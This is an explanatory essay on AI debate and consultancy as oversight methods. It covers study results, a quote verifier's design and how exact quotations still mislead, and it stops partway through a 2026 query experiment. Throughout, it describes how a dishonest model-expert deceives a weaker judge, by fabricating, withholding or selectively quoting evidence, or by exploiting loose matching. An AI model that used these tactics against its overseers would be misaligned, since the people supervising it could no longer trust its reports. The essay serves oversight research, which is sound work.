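A static format is a sensible default for debates with fixed answers and a source to quote from. Interaction requires a person to be available between rounds, and the transcript reflects that one judge's doubts. Several judges can read the same static transcript, and their verdicts can be pooled. Khan and colleagues found large gains from pooling and none from questions, so adding a second independent judge is probably a better use of human time than letting the first one ask questions.

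Letting judges request another round without saying why takes fewer resources and keeps part of the benefit, since debaters never know which speech will be their last. This right alone does not prevent hasty verdicts. The New York judges had it and still sometimes stopped immediately after changing their minds. Preventing such verdicts requires the compulsory extra round that Michael and colleagues proposed.

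Questions are more valuable when the judge's situation affects the answer. The questions debated in these experiments had predetermined answers, but a real user may ask something ambiguous, and the right answer may depend on why they want to know. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to gather this information before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use the conversation to persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

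## Consultancy and the choice of a fair comparison

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a version of the same task without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose, replacing the two debaters with a single consultant.

In their version, the organizers pick the consultant's side at random, so the consultant has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. The consultant and the judge then take turns. The consultant can write 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotation. This is twice a debater's allowance, so the judge can read as much per round as in a debate. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop, as in the New York debates.

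Nobody else points out what the consultant omits, so the judge has to find it by questioning. The New York judges learned to ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, sometimes choosing them at random. They also described how the other answer might be true and asked the consultant to disprove it. This worked better than asking for evidence for the other answer, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained none. Judges also warned one another not to trust a consultant for being responsive, since a dishonest one could seem cooperative to win their trust.

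Later studies with models simplified the procedure. Kenton and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and ran every question twice, with the consultant defending a different answer each time, so that exactly half the consultants were wrong. Tossing a coin for each session makes that true only on average.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one expert tries to satisfy a person who cannot check the answer. A model trained on human approval may mislead people on some questions, but it is hard to know which ones or how many. A consultant told to defend a wrong answer will always try to mislead, so the experimenter can measure how well judges cope.

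The even split also makes the results comparable with debate. If consultants were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by accepting everything they said without evaluating it. When they are right half the time, a judge who does this scores 50%, the same as guessing the winner of a debate at random.

With people as the experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. They saw more in consultancies because these lasted longer and consultants quoted more in each round. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote so much because judges have no reason to trust their claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if an opponent who has read the story cannot refute it.

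However, debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, so when regular feedback sessions started, the participants had plenty of practice at judging debates but were still learning to judge consultancies. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or almost 5% after adjusting for which people judged which sessions. The adjustment does not account for practice, so some of the ten-point gap may reflect experience with the format.

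### Does forced lying make debate look good?

A more basic objection is that consultancy makes the model defend wrong answers half the time, which ordinary models do not do. Kenton and colleagues accept that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. The New York results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in the other 60%. Their text does not give a percentage for honest consultants, meaning those defending the correct answer, but judges were right 74% of the time overall. If exactly half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right 88% of the time with them, since 88 and 60 average 74.

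If *p* is the share of honest consultants, the judges' accuracy would be

accuracy = 0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

This gives the observed 74% at *p* = 0.5 and reaches debate's 84% when *p* is about 0.86. By this estimate, debate was better unless the consultant was right on more than about six questions in seven.

The 88% is an inference, and it is sensitive to the assumed even split between honest and dishonest consultants. If 54 of the 96 human consultancies had been honest and 42 dishonest, which is quite possible with random assignment, the rate with honest consultants would be 85% and the break-even point 0.96. With the numbers reversed, they would be 92% and 0.75. Michael and colleagues give both rates for the GPT-4 consultancies, which allows a partial check on the method. The rates were 74% with honest consultants and 87% with dishonest ones. Their average is 80.5%, close to the reported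 overall rate of 80%, so an even split seems a reasonable approximation there.

Forcing GPT-4 consultants to lie made debate look worse, which is the opposite of the objection. GPT-4 lied so badly in 2023 that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. If it had lied less often, accuracy in consultancy would have dropped, falling below the 78% for GPT-4 debates once more than about 69% of consultants were honest. The objection therefore applies only to consultants who can lie well.

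The formula also assumes that judges behave the same way whatever *p* is. Judges who knew that most consultants were right would probably trust them more, and so accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. This improves the average when wrong answers are rare. For judges who know *p*, the break-even point can be no higher than 0.84, because at that value they could match debate by accepting every answer.

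That option is a problem for consultancy as a practical method because, on these figures, consultancy is not the most accurate of the three methods at any value of *p*. With judges who do not adapt, accepting every answer unheard is more accurate than consultancy once *p* passes about 0.83. Debate is the most accurate of the three below 0.84, and accepting every answer is the most accurate above it.

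The main reply to the objection is that nobody knows *p* for a model that may be deceptive. A developer can measure how often the model is right on questions with known answers, but the model may behave differently when nobody can check. Training can also change *p*, because a model that is rewarded for convincing wrong answers may learn to give more of them. Debate's 84% does not depend on *p*, since one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer. A developer who is confident that the model is nearly always right has little need for this protection, but that confidence is hard to justify for the systems debate is meant to supervise. Judges also did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4, so the risk may grow as models become better at arguing.

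### Letting the consultant choose

Experimenters can let a model choose which answer to defend instead of guessing how often it would lie. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, recommends this as a harder test for debate. During training, the model chooses an answer and writes a justification, and a less expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The model receives that estimate as its reward. After training, the developer uses the model's chosen answer without consulting the judge.

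This can work even if the model tends to deceive, as long as the truth is easier to argue for. The best case for the correct answer has persuasiveness *c*<sub>c</sub>, and the best case for the incorrect answer has persuasiveness *c*<sub>i</sub>. A model that can accurately predict both values gets a higher reward by choosing the correct answer whenever *c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>. Assigned consultancy requires the same condition, and the judge must also be able to tell from a single argument whether it is as convincing as an argument for the correct answer should be.

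The New York figures look encouraging for this idea, since human consultants persuaded the judge about 88% of the time when they were right and 40% when they were wrong. But these are averages, and the wrong answer may well have been easier to defend on some questions. A model trained to win approval would choose the wrong answer on those questions.

Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is unpredictable. In one of his toy models, persuasiveness varies randomly around a mean of ε for the correct side and −ε for the incorrect side, with a much larger standard deviation σ for both. If ε is a tenth of σ, the correct side wins a debate only about 56% of the time, because the judge compares one noisy argument with another. An open consultant cannot predict the noise, so its best policy is always to choose the side with the higher mean, which is the correct side.

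The model assumes that placing two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. Khan, the first author of the 2024 study with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, objected that this comparison is the whole point of debate. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them after hearing both. Khan also pointed out that if the wrong answer is more convincing, a deceptive model in open consultancy can argue for it every time, whereas random assignment makes it defend the correct answer on half the questions.

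Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, though he thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks. His case for open consultancy is stronger for problems where the model has to work out the answer before it can argue. If a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation, for example, an open consultant can do the calculation and then choose a side. A model that is assigned a side in a debate and openly does the same calculation will undermine its own case half the time.

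Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on debate experiments, argued that *Open consultancy* compares methods under different rules. Debaters can choose their answers too. In a full training scheme, a model would choose the answer it thought most likely to win and debate it against the next most promising one. The participant concluded that open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger agreed that debate could gain the same benefit.

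Kenton and colleagues made that comparison without training the models. They built their open consultancies the same way as their open debates, by selecting the assigned sessions in which the model defended its own answer.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. Most of the model's choices were correct, so judges were still more accurate overall with open consultancy on questions with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

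The overall figures favor consultancy because the model is usually right, so a judge who accepts most of its answers will score well even without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 88% of the time, as it was on questions with a hidden text, and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. The judge will then be correct about 80% of the time (0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10), compared with 88% for accepting every answer. A model trained on these verdicts would be rewarded as often for its mistakes as for its correct answers. For training, accuracy on the model's mistakes matters more than overall accuracy, and open debate was clearly better on those mistakes.

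This result does not settle whether Roger's proposal works, because nobody had trained these consultants to convince the judge, and their wrong choices were presumably mistakes rather than lies. Consultants may also make more mistakes on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues use this to explain why judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. Discussing their study, Roger was not surprised by the poor results when the consultant was mistaken. He sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, which cannot reveal that the belief is false. A proper test would train the consultant to be persuasive while letting it choose its side, and then check whether it starts defending answers it had previously rejected.

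### Separating evidence, comparison and rebuttal

Unlike assigned consultancy, a debate gives the judge evidence for both answers, lets the judge compare them directly, and allows each expert to criticize the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds two versions of consultancy that separate these differences.

They call the ordinary version single consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates two separate sessions on the same question, one for each answer, and the experimenter averages the results. For example, a judge might give answer A an 80% chance after hearing only the case for A, and a 30% chance after hearing only the case for B. The average for A is 55%. If the judge tends to agree with whoever is speaking, the judge will overestimate A in the first session and underestimate it in the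 second, so the errors largely cancel.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together before giving one verdict, and so can compare the evidence for each side. The main difference from debate is that the consultants never see each other's arguments and so cannot rebut them.

Arnesen and colleagues tested these methods on 433 hard *QuALITY* questions, with the text hidden from the judge. The experts were copies of a small Llama 3 model trained to persuade, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. Each expert gave two speeches, and the judge could not ask questions.

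| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without rebuttals | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with rebuttals | 77% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Having evidence for both sides appears to account for about four of those points, and reading it together for another three. The remaining two may come from rebuttal or from a difference in training. The debaters had trained against opponents, while the consultants in every version had trained alone, so the debaters may have learned to make better arguments. In support of this, the debaters quoted more of the story after training, whereas the consultants seemed to quote less.

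Openings-only debates test more directly whether rebuttal helps. Each debater writes one speech without seeing the opponent's, and the judge then decides. The format is the same as double consultancy with one speech each, except that the experts are debaters. Arnesen's team found that judges were as accurate after these openings as after a full two-turn debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates and consultancies from three turns to one.

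Rebuttal may still be useful. Small models may be bad at it, or the judge may fail to use it. Debaters may also prepare more careful openings when they expect criticism, although this effect would not appear in models without debate training. The evidence so far suggests that, on reading questions, a judge benefits mainly from hearing both sides, whether or not the experts answer each other.

The judge's tendency to agree with the speaker can also make single consultancy look weaker than it is. Before its extra training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Since only half of the consultants were right, its accuracy could not have exceeded 78%, even if it had accepted every correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues note that in Khan's study, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits accuracy to below 60%. A debate judge cannot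 agree with both sides, so part of the gap between debate and consultancy in Khan's study reflects how easily this judge deferred to a single consultant. Arnesen's team trained their judge partly to remove this bias, and debate still did better than consultancy.

### Choosing the comparison

Assigned consultancy is a good way to measure how well judges resist an expert who is trying to mislead them. Researchers should report accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, because the average of the two applies only when half the consultants are dishonest. Readers who expect a different share of wrong answers can then calculate the overall accuracy for that share, as long as judges are unlikely to behave very differently under it.

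A study of why debate works should compare it with double consultancy and openings-only debate, ideally using the same trained models in all three so that differences in training do not look like effects of the format. Ensembled consultancy is useful when the judge is a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads.

A developer deciding whether to replace approval-based training needs results from the open versions of debate and consultancy, in which the experts choose their answers. These results should include how often the judge catches the model's mistakes. The developer also needs to know how accurate the model's answers are without a judge, because a method with lower accuracy than this makes the final answers worse, even if it beats consultancy.

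None of these comparisons shows whether the judge needed an expert at all, because that requires measuring how well judges do alone. Rahman and colleagues measured this in their study of COVID-19 claims, and their figures show that most of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy came from debate improving on unaided judgment.

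## How to build a quote verifier

When the judge cannot read the source, a dishonest debater can invent a story in which its answer is true. The honest debater will object, but the judge cannot check either account against the text. Khan and colleagues list this among the limits of their results, which apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. A quote verifier provides that evidence by checking each claimed quotation against the source.

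### From selecting sentences to checking them

An early design prevented invented evidence by letting models argue only with sentences selected from a passage. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), models tried to convince a judge, itself a question-answering model, of a given answer. Some searched for the best sentences by querying the judge directly, while others learned to predict its response. The selected sentences also influenced judges that the models had not been built to convince. These judges chose the answer supported by the learned models more than 46% of the time, more often than without any evidence. But every model was most convincing to the judge it had targeted, so its choices were partly fitted to that judge.

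A model that can only select sentences cannot explain why they matter. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, let the model write its own answer but required a supporting quotation. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, ran a Google search and gave the results to a language model, which then wrote a claim, the title of a document and a passage from that document, separated by special symbols. While the model wrote the passage, software restricted its output to exact text from the document. Without this restriction, and after a short period of training, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time, even though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

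The restriction guarantees that the words come from the document, but not that they support the claim. Menick and colleagues had raters check that separately, and told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced. On a filtered set of factual questions, 80% of the answers were both plausible and supported. The researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, suggested that debate might later provide a training signal against misleading quotations. In a debate, the opponent, rather than a rater, challenges a quotation that does not support the claim.

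Michael and colleagues used "certified quotes" in their debates between people, which the software highlighted in yellow so that the judge knew they were word for word. Khan and colleagues wanted something similar for commercial language models. GopherCite's restriction has to be applied as the model generates text, and outside users of a commercial model usually don't have that much control. Checking the text afterwards works with any model or person.

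### The matching procedure

The verifier that Khan and colleagues built works as follows:

1. The debater puts each quotation between a pair of tags.
2. The software converts the quotation and the whole story to lowercase and removes the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it replaces the debater's tags with tags that mark the quotation as verified. If not, the new tags mark it as unverified.
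5. The debaters and the judge see the labeled version, and the judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotes.

If N(*x*) is the text *x* after step 2, the software verifies a quote *q* from a story *S* exactly when N(*q*) is a substring of N(*S*).

The software checks only tagged quotations, so a debater could avoid the check by using ordinary quotation marks. The judge should treat untagged quotations as unverified. The debaters' instructions explain the labels and warn that repeating a quote brings no advantage. They also tell debaters to point out when an opponent's argument lacks direct quotes, which makes arguing without evidence riskier.

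The timing of the check affects which speeches the judge sees. Khan and colleagues ran the verifier on several drafts before a model chose the most persuasive one, so any failed quotation was already labelled unverified when the model chose. If the software had to cut a speech off partway through a quotation, it added a closing tag so the verifier could still check the remaining words.

Khan and colleagues describe normalizing only capital letters and punctuation. A verifier based on their procedure should also treat line breaks and repeated spaces as single spaces, or it may reject a quotation that spans two lines in the source file.

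Removing punctuation can also produce false matches. Suppose a character asks whether everybody died and another replies, "No. One survived." A debater could quote this as "No one survived," and the software would verify it. The software can prevent this error by using the normalized text to find the passage and then printing the story's own wording and punctuation instead of the debater's. A plain string search also ignores where words begin, so "able to fly the ship" matches "unable to fly the ship." Searching only for whole words prevents this.

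### Four quotations and three matchers

An invented passage shows what happens when the matching rule is stricter or looser:

> Captain Brandt read the order twice. Outside, the wind was rising. The ship had fuel for one launch. Ines could see he did not intend to leave the injured men on the moon. He burned the order and went to find a stretcher.

The question is whether Brandt planned to abandon the injured men. The table compares three matchers. One requires every character to be the same, and another uses the rule of Khan and colleagues. The third, the loose matcher, ignores punctuation and finds the stretch of the story most similar to the quotation. It counts the word additions, removals and changes needed to correct the quotation, and accepts the quotation if that count is at most 10% of the number of words in the stretch.

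| Candidate quotation | Every character | Khan and colleagues' rule | Loose matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "He burned the order and went to find a stretcher." | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Different punctuation: "Outside the wind was rising, the ship had fuel for one launch." | Unverified | Verified | Verified |
| Dropped "not": "he did intend to leave the injured men behind on the moon" | Unverified | Unverified | Verified |
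| Fabricated: "Brandt told the crew that the injured would have to stay." | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

The strictest matcher rejects a harmless change of punctuation. The loose matcher makes a much worse mistake by verifying a quotation that means the opposite of the original passage in the story. The quotation leaves out one of the passage's 13 words, so the two are 92% similar.

Raising the threshold does not solve this. A quotation that leaves out one word from a stretch of *n* words has a similarity of

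similarity = 1 − 1/*n*

A 90% threshold therefore accepts any single missing word from a passage of ten or more words, and a 95% threshold accepts one from a passage of 20 or more. A quotation that fills the New York allowance of 250 characters has about 42 words, so only a threshold above 97.6% would catch a missing "not." The verifier is most likely to miss this error in long quotations, and Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters preferred long quotations.

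Approximate matching is still useful where a mistake does little harm. Khan and colleagues used it to find the passages that human debaters had quoted, so that they could cut long stories down to the relevant parts before training a model on them. An error there only meant keeping or losing some extra text. In a debate, when an exact search fails, the software could use approximate matching to show the debater the closest real passage and let it correct the quotation before anyone else sees the speech.

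Debaters need that help less often when they copy accurately. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, unverified quotes from the honest side contributed to 3% of human judges' mistakes in consultancies and none of their mistakes in debates. Strict matching seems to have hurt honest experts very little, but these experts were GPT-4-Turbo models, whose quotations were mostly accurate. A model that copied as badly as GopherCite did without its restriction could lose up to a quarter of its evidence.

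### Gaps, short quotes and the quotation limit

A quotation with an ellipsis will usually fail the exact search because the words on either side of the gap aren't adjacent in the source. This is reasonable, because if the software checked the two halves separately and displayed them as one quotation, a debater could leave out a "not" and have "he did … intend to leave the injured men behind" verified. It is safer to make the debater tag each piece as a separate quote and to show the judge where each one comes from.

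Very short quotes, by contrast, match too easily. A debater could write that Brandt decided to leave "the injured men behind," and the verified label on those four words might make the whole sentence look reliable. A minimum length would prevent this, but it would also exclude some good evidence. In one of Khan and colleagues' transcripts, a debater arguing that a narrator had no respect for a man named Gorb quoted the curt dismissal "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." It might be better to accept short quotes but print the full sentence around them. In the Brandt example, the judge would then see the "not." This would also help against accurate but selective quotation, which no matching rule can detect.

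Printing full sentences uses up more of any quotation allowance. If the aim is to control how much of the source the judge sees, a separate allowance for quotations, as in the New York protocol, is better than a single word limit. Under a single limit, debaters can quote more by explaining less.

Software should count the quoted words. The New York prompt for GPT-4 set the quotation limit at 50 words by dividing the character limit by five. Further down, it gave the limit as 250 words, and a model can't reliably follow contradictory limits.

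A fixed limit can also prevent the judge from seeing useful context. In the New York debate about Pashkov, the spy who sold arms to some Cubans, the judge twice asked Debater B for the whole passage around the sale. B replied that it was too long for the limit and supplied what would fit. The experimenter could let the judge request passages without counting them against the debater's allowance, but would then need to limit the requests.

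### What the judge sees

In the New York transcripts, each certified quote comes with numbers giving its position in the story. The judge's screen also has a separate panel that lists the quotes in story order, whatever order the debaters used them in. Michael and colleagues added the panel to help judges see how the quotes fit together in longer debates.

The order of the quotes mattered in the Pashkov debate. B's quotes about the arms sale came from around position 2,000, while A's quotes about the planted invoice and the Cubans' arrest came from between 3,700 and 6,000. In the final comment, the judge noted that all of A's evidence came after B's and that B had not disputed it. Without the positions, the judge would have had to take A's word that the friendly sale came before the betrayal. This is only one transcript, and positions can mislead when a story has flashbacks, but they take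 almost no work to display.

The designer must also decide what to do with a quotation that fails the check. Khan and colleagues left such quotations in the speech and marked them as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes on a green background and unverified ones on yellow. The New York interface had used yellow for verified quotes, so anyone who has judged in both systems would need a warning.

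Marking failed quotes shows the judge that a debater has misquoted the source, which may be a sign of dishonesty, but the invented words stay on the screen and some judges believe them anyway. Deleting failed quotes removes that risk, but it also hides the attempt and can leave an honest debater's argument incomplete because of a copying error. The New York prompt for GPT-4 included a threat of immediate disqualification for any inexact quotation, which seems too harsh for models that misquote by accident. A sensible compromise is to give the debater one chance to correct the quotation and, if it still fails, replace it with a note that the debater offered a quote that is not in the source. The choice is a matter of judgment because none of these studies compared deleting failed quotes with marking them.

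### Making the judge use the labels

A model acting as judge may give no weight to the labels it reads. Khan and colleagues found this by editing finished transcripts for 150 questions. They either removed the quote tags from one debater's arguments or relabelled that debater's verified quotes as unverified, without changing the words. They did this for the correct debater and the incorrect debater in turn. With their first prompts, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so the judge was giving unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones.

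They then rewrote the prompt to explain the quote system more explicitly and added advice to the judge's reasoning step before the verdict. After this, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes were unverified and low when the correct debater's quotes were. The low accuracy is a good sign because the judge was discounting evidence it had been instructed not to trust.

This test is easy to repeat, and it makes sense to run it on every new judge model or prompt. If the debaters in ordinary debates happened to quote honestly, a judge that ignores the labels would still do well, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem until a debater started inventing quotations.

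### How much the quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues measured the value of quotes by running debate and consultancy in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The experts could give only quotes, only arguments in their own words, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much higher with quotes alone than with both.

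So the experts' arguments made the judge less accurate once it had the quotes. Khan and colleagues conclude that the arguments help the dishonest side, which needs them to make the evidence appear to support the wrong answer. They still kept the arguments because debates with both arguments and quotes are more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

The result supports using a verifier more strongly than it supports banning arguments. The judge was the same model as the experts, so it could probably work out how a quote related to the question. A person who has never read the story, or a weaker model, may need someone to explain who is speaking in a quote and why the quote matters. The comparison did not include human judges, although most of those surveyed said they relied mainly on quotes.

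Better debaters quoted more accurately. Among the models that Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive and had notably few unverified quotes. Claude models quoted more often but used shorter quotes. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and used more fake quotes. The researchers counted a quote as fake if it was longer than seven words and had no similarity to anything in the story. For every model, choosing the best of several drafts or revising a draft after criticism increased the number of verified quotes.

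Verified quotes probably helped these debaters win, but we can't tell how much from the correlation. A model that copies text accurately is probably also better at other parts of arguing. In addition, a rating model whose input included the labels scored the drafts, and the critic was instructed to make sure quotes matched the story exactly. Both steps may have favored verified quotes directly.

The New York figures suggest a similar difference between people and an earlier model. Counting only new material, two human debaters together quoted 362 of the 500 characters available in each round, while two GPT-4 debaters quoted 127. Judges learned to be suspicious when GPT-4 offered few quotes, or quotes unrelated to its argument, because GPT-4 was bad at making real evidence fit a false answer. A more skilled model might not show these signs.

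This kind of verifier also needs a written source that both sides accept. GopherCite did not try to filter unreliable pages out of its search results, so an exact quotation could still come from a bad source. For questions that no document settles, other tools would have to replace the string search. Michael and colleagues suggest running the code in debates about programs, and Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also warn that stronger models may know things from training that they cannot easily cite and that no specific tool could easily verify.

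## How verified quotations can still mislead

A match from a quote verifier shows only that the quoted words appear in the source, in that order. A debater can still mislead the judge with an exact quotation by misrepresenting what it means in context, or by choosing one that is atypical of the source, irrelevant to the question, or false.

Suppose the invented story about Captain Brandt were longer. The question is still whether he planned to abandon the injured men on the moon, and a debater arguing that he did has several exact quotations to choose from:

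- "Brandt sealed the hatch and left them there" comes from a nightmare that Ines has, so the event never happened.
- "They are slowing us down" is something Brandt says once, when he is tired. In a dozen other scenes he gives the injured men his own rations, so the remark is not representative.
- "The ship had fuel for one launch" is accurate but irrelevant, because one launch could carry everybody.
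- "The captain told us to leave them" is what a deserter tells an inquiry, and the deserter is lying.

Printing the full sentence around each quotation would not expose any of these problems, because the nightmare may begin a page earlier and readers may not learn that the deserter lied until the last chapter.

In a draft speech that Khan and colleagues published, a debater argued that a story's narrator does not see a man named Gorb as a hero. It quoted the narrator refusing to believe Gorb, "even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually," and then claimed that the narrator never expresses admiration. The quotation nearly contradicts that claim. A verifier can confirm that the quotation appears in the story, but it cannot check a claim about what the rest of the story does not contain. GPT-4-Turbo, which rated the draft without having read the story, still gave the debater's answer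 a probability of about 95%.

### What judges missed

Two research teams reviewed every wrong verdict in their main experiments with human judges and recorded what had contributed to it. Michael and colleagues reviewed sessions with human experts, and Khan and colleagues reviewed sessions with GPT-4-Turbo. A verdict could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The teams used similar but not identical categories, and a dash means that a category did not apply or that the team did not use it.

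| Contributed to the mistake | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Honest expert used the evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
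| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 0% | – | 21% | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | – | 5% | – | 26% |
| Correct answer required large inferences | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

In consultancy, the main problem was selective quotation. The dishonest consultants in the GPT-4-Turbo sessions often quoted passages that made their answer plausible and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often did not get it, but this did not show that a consultant was dishonest, because an honest one would have had none to give.

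Khan and colleagues found that the most common fault in debate was an omission by the honest debater, who often failed to quote a passage from the story that clearly demonstrated the correct answer or clearly disproved something the opponent had said. Honest debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds.

These percentages are shares of mistakes. Because judges made fewer mistakes in debate, the gap between the methods is easier to see as a share of all sessions. In the New York study, withheld evidence contributed to about 13 wrong verdicts in 96 consultancies between people (14%), and the honest side's poor use of evidence contributed to about 11 wrong verdicts in 154 debates (7%). In the later study, judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so the corresponding rates were roughly 16% and 8%. Only dishonest consultants have a reason to withhold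 the decisive passage, and about half the consultants were dishonest, so a judge facing a dishonest consultant was misled in this way about three times in ten.

In both analyses, the researchers knew the correct answer when they assigned causes, and it is easy to find a better quotation once you know what it has to prove. They also looked only at wrong verdicts, so we do not know how often an honest debater overlooked the best passage and won anyway. The New York counts are so small that reclassifying one session would change a figure by four percentage points.

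Michael and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from this pattern that the honest side should use evidence poorly less often as debaters improve, whereas more skilled consultants should find it easier to withhold evidence from a lone judge. The prediction about consultants seems safe. The one about debaters is less certain because, as they acknowledge, the dishonest debater would improve too.

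### Why the remedy is an opponent

A verifier checks only the quotations it is given, so it cannot detect that a debater has left out the sentence in which Ines wakes up. An opponent who has read the story can quote that sentence, and the verifier then confirms that it is real. The judge needs an opponent because a set of genuine quotations may have been chosen to mislead, and needs a verifier to tell which of two conflicting accounts of the story is invented.

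A simple calculation shows how much an opponent can add. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that a passage contradicting the expert's answer exists only if the expert is dishonest. The judge asks for contrary evidence. If the expert is dishonest, the passage comes to light with probability *r*. When nothing comes to light, the probability that the expert is honest is

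probability of honesty = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If a dishonest consultant would hand over the passage one time in ten (*r* = 0.1), a judge who asks for it and gets nothing is only 53% sure. If an opponent would find and quote it nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9), the absence of a contrary quotation makes the judge 91% sure. The absence of a quotation is much better evidence when someone had both the knowledge and the motive to provide it.

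The wrong answers in these experiments were chosen because they were tempting, so real stories usually contain some passages that seem to count against the correct answer too. The judge then has to weigh one selection of quotations against another. An opponent still helps, because it can explain that a quoted line comes from a nightmare or that a fact is irrelevant to the question.

The table also shows the limits of this remedy, since every debate that went wrong had an opponent present. In about a quarter of them, the honest debater did not respond adequately to the other side, and in a quarter or more the judge overlooked something clear. Some answers also have no decisive passage to quote. A character's slow loss of confidence may be obvious to anyone who reads the whole story but impossible to show in a few short extracts. Quotations cannot prove a true claim that something never happens,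 although a single quotation can refute a false one.

The way Khan and colleagues prepared their speeches may have contributed to the 67% figure. For each speech in their main human experiment, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts without access to the story. It compared each draft with a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserted that its own answer was best. It could therefore select a convincing draft, but it could not detect whether all 16 had missed the best quotation. The researchers also tried having a critic with access to the story suggest overlooked quotations, but debaters were less persuasive with this method than with selection among drafts.

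### When the judge misreads the label

A label showing whether a quotation is verified helps only if the judge gives it the right weight. Model judges believed quotations marked unverified until Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt. Human judges can also be too trusting. In 14% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the human judge accepted a dishonest consultant's answer without any plausible evidence for it.

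A judge that has learned to distrust unverified quotations may start to treat "verified" as meaning "correct." If it literally followed an instruction to trust verified quotes, it would believe the lying deserter. A safer prompt would say that the label confirms only the wording, and that the judge must still decide who is speaking and whether the passage matters. This suggestion is based on how the labels work, because the published tests checked whether judges discounted unverified quotes, not whether they overrated verified ones.

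### A few factual queries can make a judge worse

A small 2026 experiment, which one author posted on a forum, suggests that overrating a confirmed fact is a real danger. The author had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question three times, for 318 debates of three rounds each. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and it saw neither the description nor any verified quotations.

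Instead, the judge could ask a limited number of questions of a checking model that had the description. After reading the finished debate, the judge picked an assertion and asked whether the text supported it. The checker, another copy of the 70B model, was to answer "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

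| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | Not tested |

The 70B judge erred about five times as often with two queries as with none. The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two kinds of failure.

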